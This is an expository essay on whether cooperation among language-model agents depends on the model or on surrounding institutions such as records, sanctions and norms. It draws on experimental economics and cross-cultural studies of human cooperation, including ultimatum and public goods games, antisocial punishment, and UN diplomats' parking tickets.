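# Is cooperative AI behaviour a property of the model or of its institutions?

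## What does it mean to ask whether cooperation belongs to the model or to its institutions?

Companies now use language models as AI agents, systems that take actions such as making trades, calling tools or playing moves in a game, rather than only answering questions. Many of these agents deal with one another, sometimes in social dilemmas, where each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated. When agents do cooperate, the cause may be what the model's training has inclined it to do, or it may be the institution around the model, which includes rules, penalties, records of past conduct and shared expectations. The cause may also be the fit between a particular model and a particular institution, in which case neither explains the behaviour without the other.

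Suppose an agent does joint jobs with other agents on an online marketplace and then proposes how to split the fee. The marketplace publishes every split, and for months the agent has offered its partners half. Its owner then moves it to another marketplace, which keeps no records and where partners rarely meet twice. The owner might expect the agent to keep offering half because it is fair. Or the owner might expect it to offer whatever other agents offer there, because the published records were the reason it had offered half. A cautious owner might not predict either until someone had tested this agent in a place without records.

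In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test on five small models whose weights anyone can download. Each agent played against a stranger. In half of the trials, the instructions said that future opponents would see a record of the agent's choice; in the other half, they said that the choice was anonymous and left no record. Telling agents that their choice would be recorded raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among models trained to reason at length before answering, and by 3.9 points among ordinary instruction-following models. The wording alone produced the difference, since each trial ended after one round and the record could not hurt the agent. These models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

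### Institutions, regimes and dispositions

For such experiments, an institution is the rules of an interaction and what upholds them: enforcement, records, reputation and shared norms. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". *Institutions* (Greif and Kingston, 2011) compares this definition with a rival view, in which people's behaviour depends mainly on what they expect others to do. Americans drive on the right because they expect everyone else to, and they would continue even if the law didn't require it.

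Rules that nobody follows show why the longer definition is needed. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and it was still in force when ten ministers proposed its repeal in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, discuss this law along with American highways where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour but the police mostly tolerate speeds up to about 75, and many people drive faster than the limit. They conclude that an institution is a rule in equilibrium, meaning one that each person has reason to follow given that the others follow it. AI agents complicate this a little because developers train language models to follow written instructions, so a rule in an agent's prompt may change its behaviour even without enforcement.

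A regime is one particular setting of the institution, such as "past behaviour visible" or "sanctions allowed". A sanction is a penalty that a peer or an authority imposes on an agent for what it did. Reputation is what others know, or think they know, about an agent's past conduct. Norms are harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes them as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, which social sanctions typically keep in place. Another entry, *Social Norms*, presents them as self-fulfilling expectations among people who prefer to conform if others do. For work on AI agents, it helps to call any shared expectation about what one should do a norm, whether or not a penalty backs it, because an experimenter can then remove the penalty and see whether the norm persists.

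The model contributes its disposition, which is what it tends to do because of its training, before a regime gives it reasons to do otherwise. Nobody can observe a disposition in isolation, because even a game with no records, penalties or conversation has rules, so an agent playing it is still acting under a regime.

### Three games and their payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Jung and colleagues used, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does, as one of their models worked out in its written reasoning. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average, while defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is larger for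 every p. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. People usually offer far more, but an even split is ambiguous because the proposer may like fairness or may simply fear a refusal. The dictator game resolves this ambiguity by taking away the responder's power to refuse.

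The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version that Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, played with students in many countries, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to pay into a common project. Every token paid in returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including those who paid nothing. A token therefore produces 1.6 tokens for the group but costs its owner 0.6. If c is what a player pays and C is what all four pay together, that player ends with 20 − c + 0.4C. When each player pays either everything or nothing, the results are these:

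| Players who pay 20 | Each payer ends with | Each non-payer ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

All four are better off with 32 tokens each than with 20, but a lone free-rider, who takes a share of the common return without contributing, gets 44. In every row, a contributor who stops contributing gains 12 tokens, and the other three lose 8 each.

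Herrmann and colleagues also ran the game with sanctions. After seeing what everyone had contributed, a player could assign deduction points to the others, and each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Four points cancel the free-rider's gain of 12 tokens, and a fifth turns it into a loss. The underlying game is the same, but a player who cares only about tokens and expects the others to punish now has a reason to contribute.

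### Cooperating because it pays

That last player is the difficult case, because under reliable sanctions a selfish agent and a generous one may both contribute 20 tokens, and we can't tell them apart by observing them under those sanctions.

Repetition has the same effect. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, with probability δ of continuing after each round, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Defecting gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is greater than 1 when δ is above one half. Cooperation then earns more points on average, so even an agent with no concern for its partner cooperates.

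Economists call this strategic cooperation. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens (2011) explain why removing future rounds and seeing who still cooperates is not quite enough to detect it. Players with different motives may both stop cooperating in the last round. One may have been strategic from the start, while another may be a conditional cooperator (someone glad to cooperate with anyone who does the same) who expects the other player to quit.

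Reuben and Suetens ran an experiment with 180 people at Tilburg University in which one player in each pair moved first. The second player said in advance how they would respond if the first mover cooperated or defected, both if the game continued and if it ended. Some people returned cooperation only if the game continued, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. Others returned it even in the last round, which they call strong reciprocity. The two groups act alike in every round but the last. Because the second player responds to a known move, pessimism about the partner cannot explain a defection in that round. They found that most of the cooperation was strategic.

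The marketplace owner has the same problem. If the agent offers less when nobody keeps records, it may have been fair only to keep a good record, or it may expect strangers to treat it badly and be responding in kind. To find out which, the owner has to vary both the records and what the agent believes about its partners.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that a model "is cooperative", or that good institutions will "make agents cooperate", the statement could mean any of the following.

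- (a) The model cooperates whatever the regime.
- (b) The model has a stable response profile, so its behaviour varies between regimes, but predictably.
- (c) The regime alone fixes behaviour, so models are interchangeable.

A response profile lists how one model behaves under each of several regimes. The marketplace agent, for example, might offer half when splits go on record, a fifth when they do not, and 45 per cent when partners can impose a fine. An owner who believes (a) expects the agent to offer half on the new marketplace. One who believes (b) looks up the profile's entry for regimes without records, which is a fifth. One who believes (c) ignores the agent's history and asks what other agents offer there.

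If a cooperative model stops cooperating under even one regime, (a) is false for that model. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an older generation of models. Agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in one group and then a single game with nine strangers and no history. GPT-4.1 began the ten rounds as the most generous of three models but mostly contributed very little in the game with strangers. *CoopEval* (2026) provides similar evidence from a mixed population of models, which went from 7% of the best achievable collective welfare to 23% with a reputation system and to 80% with contracts. If all of those models had fitted (a), the contracts could have improved almost nothing. No finite set of tests can prove (a), and tests under regimes that reward cooperation barely support it.

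A profile that does not repeat would count against (b). Psychologists argued for decades over whether people's behaviour is consistent across situations, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) applies this person-situation debate to language models. Many moral benchmarks assume that a model has stable values or traits. Critics of that assumption in humans cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. If such details can change a model's entries, its profile is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

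Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, offered the best-known reply and a method. Observers at a summer camp watched children for an average of 167 hours each and noted how they reacted in five situations, such as a peer's teasing or an adult's warning. The researchers then plotted each child's profile of verbal aggression from two separate samples of incidents and compared the two profiles. One child's profiles correlated at 0.89. This child was far more aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than them when a peer made a friendly approach. Another child's profiles correlated at only 0.49. Evidently, how well claim (b) holds can vary between individuals.

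Two details of Mischel and Shoda's method matter for AI agents. First, they subtracted the average reaction to each situation before comparing profiles. Otherwise any two profiles would look alike, because most children get angrier when teased than when praised. Second, they defined situations by their psychological features rather than by place, so that what they learned about teasing might hold in the dining hall as well as on the playground. The equivalent for an agent is to record how it behaves in the situation "without records" rather than on one named marketplace. The retest needs more care with a model than with a child. Hu and colleagues, for instance, set their models to give the same output each time for the same input, so a second identical run adds no evidence. The repeat has to change something that ought not to matter, such as the names or the wording.

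Claim (c) fails if different models behave differently under the same regime, and most of the evidence so far suggests that they do. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports a contribution game with no manager and no communication in which Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. (Claude contributed an average of 10 tokens out of 20, so "cooperating" did not mean contributing everything.) *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found markedly different levels of cooperation among models with the same incentives and network of contacts. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on the prisoner's dilemma and found that each was either far more cooperative than people usually are or entirely uncooperative.

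I would not read the gap between 100% and zero as a pure difference in disposition, though.

Each model in that game played with copies of itself, so Claude met generous partners and Qwen met partners who gave nothing. If expectations about others are part of an institution, as in Greif and Kingston's rival view, then the models played under different institutions despite having the same written rules. A fairer test of (c) would place different models, one at a time, among the same partners. It would also include strong regimes, because models may differ widely in a bare game but hardly at all under a contract that removes the gain from defecting. In that case, (c) would be false in general but still a decent guide to some marketplaces.

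Claims (b) and (c) can both be true. If every model had the same profile and that profile never changed, each model would be perfectly predictable, yet the regime would account for all the variation in cooperation. A stable profile is therefore evidence about the model only where it differs from the profiles of other models, which is a further reason to subtract the average. Measuring how much of the variation comes from models and how much from regimes requires experiments that vary both together.

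### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

None of the three claims implies that cooperation is good. Sellers who agree to keep prices high face a social dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the rest, but all earn more if nobody does. When they succeed, their customers pay more. Herrmann and colleagues begin their list of activities that depend on cooperation with warfare, ahead of hunting, voting and paying taxes.

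Some institutions exist to prevent cooperation. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a survey of rules that researchers have tried or suggested for AI agents, mentions a public regulator that would impose escalating penalties for collusion in agent markets. Under such a regulator, an agent would behave well by defecting on its fellow sellers, but an agent that fitted claim (a) perfectly would keep colluding with them. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was in the game and who outside it was harmed.

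## How does cooperation differ between human societies?

Early comparisons of people living under different institutions found little difference in their behaviour. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played the ultimatum game in much the same way, and average offers in industrialised societies were typically between 40 and 50% of the money. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26% on average, and responders refused only one offer.

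### Fifteen small-scale societies

Twelve field researchers took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in twelve countries to find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports how 564 pairs of people played. The players were anonymous to each other, each pair played once, and the stakes were worth at least a day's local wages. With only one round, selfish players had no reason to be generous for the sake of later rounds, although responders could still refuse their offers.

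Average offers ran from about a quarter of the money, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Tsimane responders in Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30% or less, while Hadza foragers in Tanzania refused 24% of offers, including 9 of the 21 that gave them a fifth or less. Au and Gnau villagers in Papua New Guinea sometimes offered more than half, and refused high offers about as often as low ones. None of the fifteen societies played as if everyone cared only about money.

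Proposers in the ultimatum game may have offered as much as they did only because they feared refusal. Henrich and colleagues tested this by using the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most on average. In every society where they could estimate this, people offered more than that amount, although in about half of those societies the difference could have been chance. Proposers who did not know how likely refusal was and assumed the worst might also have offered that much. Dictator games, played in three of the societies, avoid this problem because the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma of Kenya gave 31% of the stake, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, or 60 to 86% of what each group offered in the ultimatum game.

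The team then tried to explain the differences with two indices. "Payoffs to cooperation" ranks societies by how much people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga rank at the bottom because their families largely support themselves, and Lamalera ranks at the top because hunting a whale takes a large crew. "Aggregate market integration" averages three rankings: how often people trade in markets, how large their settlements are, and how many decisions they make above the household level. The field researchers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbours until nobody needed to move.

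The two indices together account for 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. With offers as a share of the money, the fitted equation is:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × payoffs to cooperation + 0.012 × market integration

Lamalera scores 7 and 9 on the two indices, so the equation predicts an offer of about 52%, somewhat below the actual offer. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, so it predicts about 34%, well above what they offered.

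The 47% describes averages. A person's society accounts for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and multiplying the two figures suggests that the indices account for roughly 6% of that variation. The individual traits that the researchers measured, including sex, age, schooling and wealth, did not consistently predict how people played, either in the whole sample or within each society.

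Contact with markets did not predict individual play either, which is some evidence against the idea that trading teaches people to be fair. In six of the societies, people who had worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours, and they clearly offered more only among the Orma. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was their village, but the village's distance from the only market town made no difference. Perhaps whole communities adopt a norm regardless of which members trade, or perhaps the market index stands in for something else that varies between societies.

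### Games that resemble daily life

Henrich and colleagues suggest that people played the games much as they deal with one another every day. The Orma recognised the public goods game at once and named it after the *harambee*, a collection from households for community projects such as a road or a school. They contributed 58% of their money on average. Lamalera's whalers divide each catch into set shares for the crew, the sail maker and many others. Hadza hunters share meat under pressure and sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into camp, which fits their low offers and frequent refusals. In Au and Gnau villages, accepting a large gift creates an obligation, so it makes sense to refuse one.

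These parallels are persuasive but loose, because the researchers drew them after seeing the results. The Tsimane live much as the Machiguenga do, with little cooperation outside the family, but they contributed 54% in the public goods game, compared with the Machiguenga's 22%. The Aché of Paraguay share meat widely and made generous offers in the ultimatum game, but the experimenter had explained the game by comparing it to dividing the fat of a hunted animal. The instructions may therefore have caused some of the resemblance to meat-sharing.

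Daily life could influence how people play a game in two ways. People might acquire a general disposition, such as fairness, and apply it everywhere. Or they might ask themselves which familiar situation the game resembles and follow the rule for that situation. Evidence from the Orma favours the second explanation, although only 24 men played the public goods game. Wealthier Orma households are supposed to give more to a *harambee*, and wealthier men did contribute more in the public goods game. Wealth made no difference to what the Orma offered in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a *harambee*. The second explanation makes behaviour in a new setting harder to predict, because one has to know what the setting will remind the player of.

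An ultimatum game played in Conambo, Ecuador, comes close to a fair test of whether an institution alone determines behaviour. Achuar and Quichua people live there together and often intermarry. The experimenter paired players at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal for a given offer. Achuar proposers offered 43% of the stake on average and Quichua proposers 25%. Since the rules, the place and the pool of responders were the same, the difference must come from the proposers themselves, whether from a taste for fairness or a belief about what responders would accept. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 29 pairs.

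People from different societies may also respond differently when the rules change. Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which reducing anonymity made Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, much more cooperative in a public goods game but had no effect on Canadians.

### The same right to punish in sixteen cities

Herrmann and colleagues looked for such differences on a larger scale. They recruited 1,120 students in sixteen cities, similar in age and mostly middle-class, and had them play the four-person public goods game for real money. Each group stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and nobody learned who had punished them.

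Without punishment, contributions dwindled almost everywhere, and the city averages ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens out of 20. With punishment, they ranged from 5.7 to 18, or from 29% to 90% of what players had. Six of the cities give an idea of the variety:

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
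| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Melbourne contributed less than students in Athens when nobody could punish, but more than twice as much as them when everybody could. The order reversed because the two groups responded differently to the same rule, which statisticians call an interaction effect. Allowing punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities and made no clear difference in the other five.

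The cities differed mainly in whom people punished. Players punished free-riders everywhere, at rates that varied only modestly. In some cities, however, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Muscat and Athens, which had the most. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

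A player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them, and each deduction point costs three tokens. Contributing therefore pays only if the player expects keeping the tokens to bring over four more deduction points than contributing them. When people punish contributors and free-riders equally, harsher punishment makes everyone poorer without giving anyone a reason to contribute. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. Three people punishing at that rate would cost a free-rider about 25 tokens, or twice the gain from keeping all 20.

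The formal rule was the same in every city. It allowed players to punish one another, and they decided what to use punishment for. A designer who lets AI agents fine one another would be just as uncertain about who would be fined.

### Why people punish contributors

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge the most likely reason that players punished high contributors. Players who had been punished in one round tended to punish contributors more in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were natural suspects. Some players may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, which they could do by punishing anyone, because punishing cost less than being punished. Some may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad, and some may have wanted everyone to behave alike.

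Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested the last of these ideas in two experiments with more than a thousand people from an online panel. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma against a series of computer-controlled partners. For half of the participants, 60% of partners cooperated, and for the rest 60% defected. Defectors punished cooperators more when cooperators were in the majority, the opposite of what we would expect if people punished others for being unusual. This fits resentment better than conformity, although it doesn't explain why Athens and Boston differed.

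Herrmann and colleagues used surveys to score each country's norms of civic cooperation by how strongly its residents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and dodging fares on public transport. They also used an index of the rule of law, based on the quality of police, courts and contract enforcement. Players punished contributors more harshly in countries with weak civic norms and in countries with a weak rule of law, and both links held when the analysis included the two measures together. Players punished free-riders more harshly where civic norms were strong, but the rule of law was not clearly linked to how harshly they did so.

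Informal punishment appears to work better alongside good formal institutions, although one might expect it to work best where courts are weak and people have to rely on themselves. Herrmann and colleagues suggest this may be because people shun private revenge where they trust the law.

The link between antisocial punishment and national institutions is probably less certain than it seems from Herrmann and colleagues' analysis, because they calculated their margins of error as if every group of four players were independent evidence. The analysis covers almost 20,000 decisions, but the sixteen cities lie in only fifteen countries, and each country has one score for civic norms and one for the rule of law. The differences in play between the cities do not depend on how the margins of error were calculated.

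In cities where players later punished contributors heavily, players already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment. They may have come to the game expecting less from strangers, or less inclined to contribute.

### Markets, religion and honesty

A second round of fieldwork addressed some of the weaknesses of the first. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) worked with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. They measured market integration, which the first round had ranked, as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share was 0% for the Hadza and 100% in Missouri.

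Average offers in the dictator game rose with the share of food that a community bought, which accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. Fear of refusal cannot explain this result, because recipients in that game cannot refuse an offer. The predicted offer was about 23 percentage points higher in a community that buys all of its food and follows Islam or Christianity than in one that buys none and follows a local religion. Religion's part in this difference is doubtful, because its effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between continents, while the market effect remained. Markets, religion and a range of personal characteristics together accounted for only 8 to 14% of the variation between individuals.

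People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. In the statistical model, the most common response in a community of 50 people was to accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below half. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues argue that reputation sustains cooperation where everyone knows everyone, and that larger communities need punishment instead. *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2019) supports the part about reputation. In a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities in northwestern China, those in small, stable communities gave more, so people in larger and more modern communities are not always more generous.

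Adding a punisher did not reliably make offers fairer either. In one of the 2010 games, a third player could pay to reduce the money of someone who had made a low offer. Average offers were usually lower in this game than in the dictator game, and the researchers left the reason open.

Gächter and Schulz (2016) studied lying instead of sharing in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*. Their participants rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. *The role of oxytocin on self‐serving lying* describes a similar task, in which a report of one to five pays that number of units and a six pays nothing. Honest reports would earn 2.5 units on average, so a large group that averages well above that almost certainly includes liars, but nobody can tell who lied. Gächter and Schulz found that people claimed more in countries where corruption, tax evasion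 and electoral fraud were common. Participants have no partner in this task, so a low opinion of the other player can't explain the lies. People may find it easier to excuse small lies if they think everyone around them cheats.

*What Deters Crime?* reports smaller differences between countries, using another version of the task in other countries. In its die task, run in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, the share of reports that favoured the participant ranged only from 56% in Portugal to 60% in the United States. Five countries are too few to overturn the earlier result, but their order is not what corruption levels would predict.

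### A meta-analysis that finds almost no difference

*Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation* (Spadaro, Graf and colleagues, 2022) poses the most serious challenge to all of this. It combined 1,506 studies of cooperation between strangers in 70 societies and tested 17 preregistered hypotheses about religion, trust, collectivism, how freely people can change their relationships, and institutions such as the rule of law. After adjustment for ten features of study design, cooperation varied very little between societies, and none of the proposed factors explained that variation. The same analysis within the United States, using 514 studies from 41 states, led to the same conclusions.

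Spadaro and colleagues found no link with institutions, not even a weak one, in about a hundred times as many studies as Herrmann and colleagues had cities. When a study compares only fifteen countries on dozens of national indicators, some indicators will match the results by luck. Spadaro and colleagues reduced this risk by registering their hypotheses in advance. They conclude that earlier work may have exaggerated the differences between modern societies. Differences may still be larger among people like the Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera.

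*Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences in cooperation between countries, based on a single experiment with 50,339 people in 125 countries. Interviewers from the Gallup World Poll offered each person a choice between $100 and $70, adjusted for local prices. If both that person and an unknown partner from the same country chose $70, a climate charity would receive $400. Worldwide, 69% of people cooperated by choosing $70, but the rate was 28% in Egypt and above 90% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. National rates varied four times as much as chance would produce. An index of institutional quality accounted for 29% of the variation between countries.

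Andre and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies in the meta-analysis. About 85% of them used students, 80% used Western samples, and the games differed in group size, payment, communication and other ways. The country scores that Spadaro and colleagues extracted do not correlate with the new national rates or with the results of an earlier study in which about 18,000 people in 42 countries played the same prisoner's dilemma. The two single-game studies do agree with each other, though only modestly. This suggests that the meta-analysis scores contain a lot of noise, which can hide real differences.

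The global experiment's cooperation rates are also hard to interpret. Suppose a participant values the charity's $400 at v dollars and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating costs $30, so it is worthwhile if qv is greater than 30. A participant who cares nothing for the charity should therefore refuse even if the partner is certain to cooperate, because mutual cooperation earns neither player any extra money. A low national rate could mean that people distrust strangers, care little about global warming, or doubt the money would reach the charity. Countries with higher rates do have more blood donors, so the measure probably captures something beyond views on the climate. But Gallup also tended to interview by telephone in rich countries and face to face in poor ones. Rich countries tend to have better institutions, so an apparent effect of institutions could partly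 reflect the interview method.

Both studies may be partly right. Herrmann and colleagues found that cities differed by up to 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it, so societies may differ less in how much they cooperate overall than in how they respond to particular rules. Meta-analyses usually adjust for a feature such as punishment by assuming that it has the same effect everywhere, but its effect differed across the sixteen cities. This can't be the whole explanation, because the global experiment found large differences without any punishment. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, also found a national pattern when they pooled existing studies, and reported that a country's individualism predicted results in the dictator game and in a game about tax evasion.

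The meta-analysis is the best guide to how students behave in ordinary laboratory games, and it gives little reason to expect their nationality to affect cooperation much. Whether nationality matters in whole populations is an open question. The evidence that societies with good institutions cooperate more currently comes mostly from one large study that used an unusual game.

### Causes that could run either way

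Even a secure correlation would not establish the cause. Henrich and colleagues admit of their two indices that "We have no way of knowing the direction of causality". Honest courts may teach people to trust strangers, but they are also easier to run where people already disapprove of bribes. Similarly, markets may spread fastest where people already treat strangers fairly. Andre and colleagues make no causal claim because they think institutions and cooperation developed together over a long time.

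Their results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of institutions. Taken alone, the rule of law accounts for about 25% of the variation in national cooperation rates, the historical prevalence of infectious disease for about 33%, individualism for 40% in the countries with data, and the tightness of traditional kinship for 27%. These percentages overlap because the same countries tend to score high or low on all four measures. Someone who saw only the figure for the rule of law or for disease might conclude that better courts or better sanitation would raise cooperation.

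Migration probably does not explain the link between markets and fairness. Fair-minded people could be moving to market towns, but *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* cites research that found the same link in 57 Ethiopian communities where customary land rights tie people to the place they live. Andre and colleagues compared migrants living in the same country and found that those whose ancestries were further apart differed more in how often they cooperated. Since these migrants now share national institutions, some of the difference must have come with them or their families. This is evidence against the view that present institutions alone determine behaviour, although the institutions of the old country may have shaped what the migrants brought.

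The choice of people and games limits the evidence further. Students at one university are a poor sample of a country, and some societies' reputations rest on even weaker evidence. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* reports that average giving in the dictator game fell within the normal range among the Ik, whom scholars had long cited as proof that a culture can make people selfish. The study used a small convenience sample.

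How people fine anonymous strangers in punishment games may also have little to do with how they uphold rules at home. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes a study of 444 transgressions among Mentawai farmers in Indonesia, in which victims demanded compensation or punishment but uninvolved third parties did not punish. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties often took part in customary court cases, mainly to repair relationships. People who punish little in the games might simply be used to settling disputes by other means.

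Any two societies differ in their people as well as their institutions. To separate the effects of the two, an experimenter has to change the institution while keeping the people the same.

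## Do people stay cooperative when their institutions change?

Diplomats at the United Nations in New York came close to meeting this condition. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity meant the city could write them parking tickets but could not make them pay. The city then gained a way to penalise them, while their jobs and the streets they parked on stayed the same.

*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses New York City's parking records to compare UN missions from 149 countries. Illegal parking is a minor social dilemma, because each driver saves time by blocking a loading bay or a fire hydrant, but everyone is better off if nobody does it. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million.

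Penalties are not the only thing that keeps people in line. Diplomats could ignore parking tickets without penalty, but missions from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had no unpaid tickets, while Kuwait's had 249 a year for each diplomat. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country with as little corruption as Norway would collect about 80% fewer tickets than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria. The pattern also held for tickets written at night and well away from the UN, so work errands do not explain it. But the pattern was loose, with a raw correlation of only 0.18 between a country's corruption score and its tickets per diplomat. Kuwait had the most tickets but did not have a bad score.

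In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by about 98%. These six missions show how unevenly they fell:

| Mission | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before penalties | After penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
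| Benin | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |

Kuwait's diplomats had about 17 times as many tickets as Italy's before penalties were introduced and less than a fifth as many afterwards. This reversal may not mean much, because the missions were small (Benin's had eight diplomats) and one or two drivers could have caused it. Across all the countries, the ratio of tickets between diplomats from more and less corrupt countries stayed roughly the same, although the estimate is imprecise. The absolute differences almost vanished. Someone who predicted a diplomat's tickets from the regime alone, ignoring nationality, would have been wrong by dozens a year under the old regime, but rarely by more than one or two under the new one. The claim that the regime alone determines behaviour was therefore nearly right only once there were penalties.

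The norms that diplomats brought with them also weakened. Diplomats collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel think diplomats gradually learned that they wouldn't be punished. The paper reports an increase of 8.4% a month, but its table lists the variable as the logarithm of months, which would mean about 6% for each doubling of a diplomat's stay. The difference between diplomats from more and less corrupt countries is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

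Some diplomats may have parked legally because they feared embarrassment or trouble at work when they returned home. Fisman and Miguel give reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. If some diplomats did park legally for this reason, their home institutions were still influencing them, so their good behaviour abroad is weaker evidence of their own values.

### Habits formed in twenty minutes

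Governments choose their diplomats, so diplomats from two countries may differ in more than the norms they grew up with. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand avoided this problem by randomly assigning 96 people at a Harvard laboratory to one of two artificial environments. Participants spent less than 20 minutes in their environment, and the researchers then observed how they treated others when nothing enforced cooperation.

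In both environments, people played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with a series of partners. In the cooperative environment, each pair continued after a round with probability 7/8, for an average of 7 more rounds, and defecting against a cooperator gained 1 unit. In the uncooperative one, they continued with probability 1/8, for an average of one seventh of a round, and defecting gained 2 units. In both, a player who lost a partner's cooperation earned 3 units less in every later round. A defection that ended cooperation therefore gained 1 unit and lost an average of 21 in the cooperative environment, but gained 2 and lost about 0.4 in the uncooperative one. As expected, people mostly learned to cooperate in the cooperative environment and to defect in the uncooperative one.

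Everyone then played the same one-shot games. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% of their money in the dictator game, compared with 9.5% for people from the uncooperative one. In a trust game, one player can hand over money, which triples, and the other decides how much to return. People from the cooperative environment returned 33.7% and the others 22.1%.

Those from the uncooperative environment also expected less from their partners, but this cannot directly explain how much they gave in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision. They might still have thought worse of the recipients, who had been in the same session. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans and recipients who had not played the earlier games. People still gave more after the cooperative environment (27.4% against 16.5%).

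In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment spent more on punishing selfish strangers. They almost never punished anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some people from the uncooperative environment did, although the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a few minutes of bad incentives can produce a weaker form of the antisocial punishment that was more common in Athens than in Boston.

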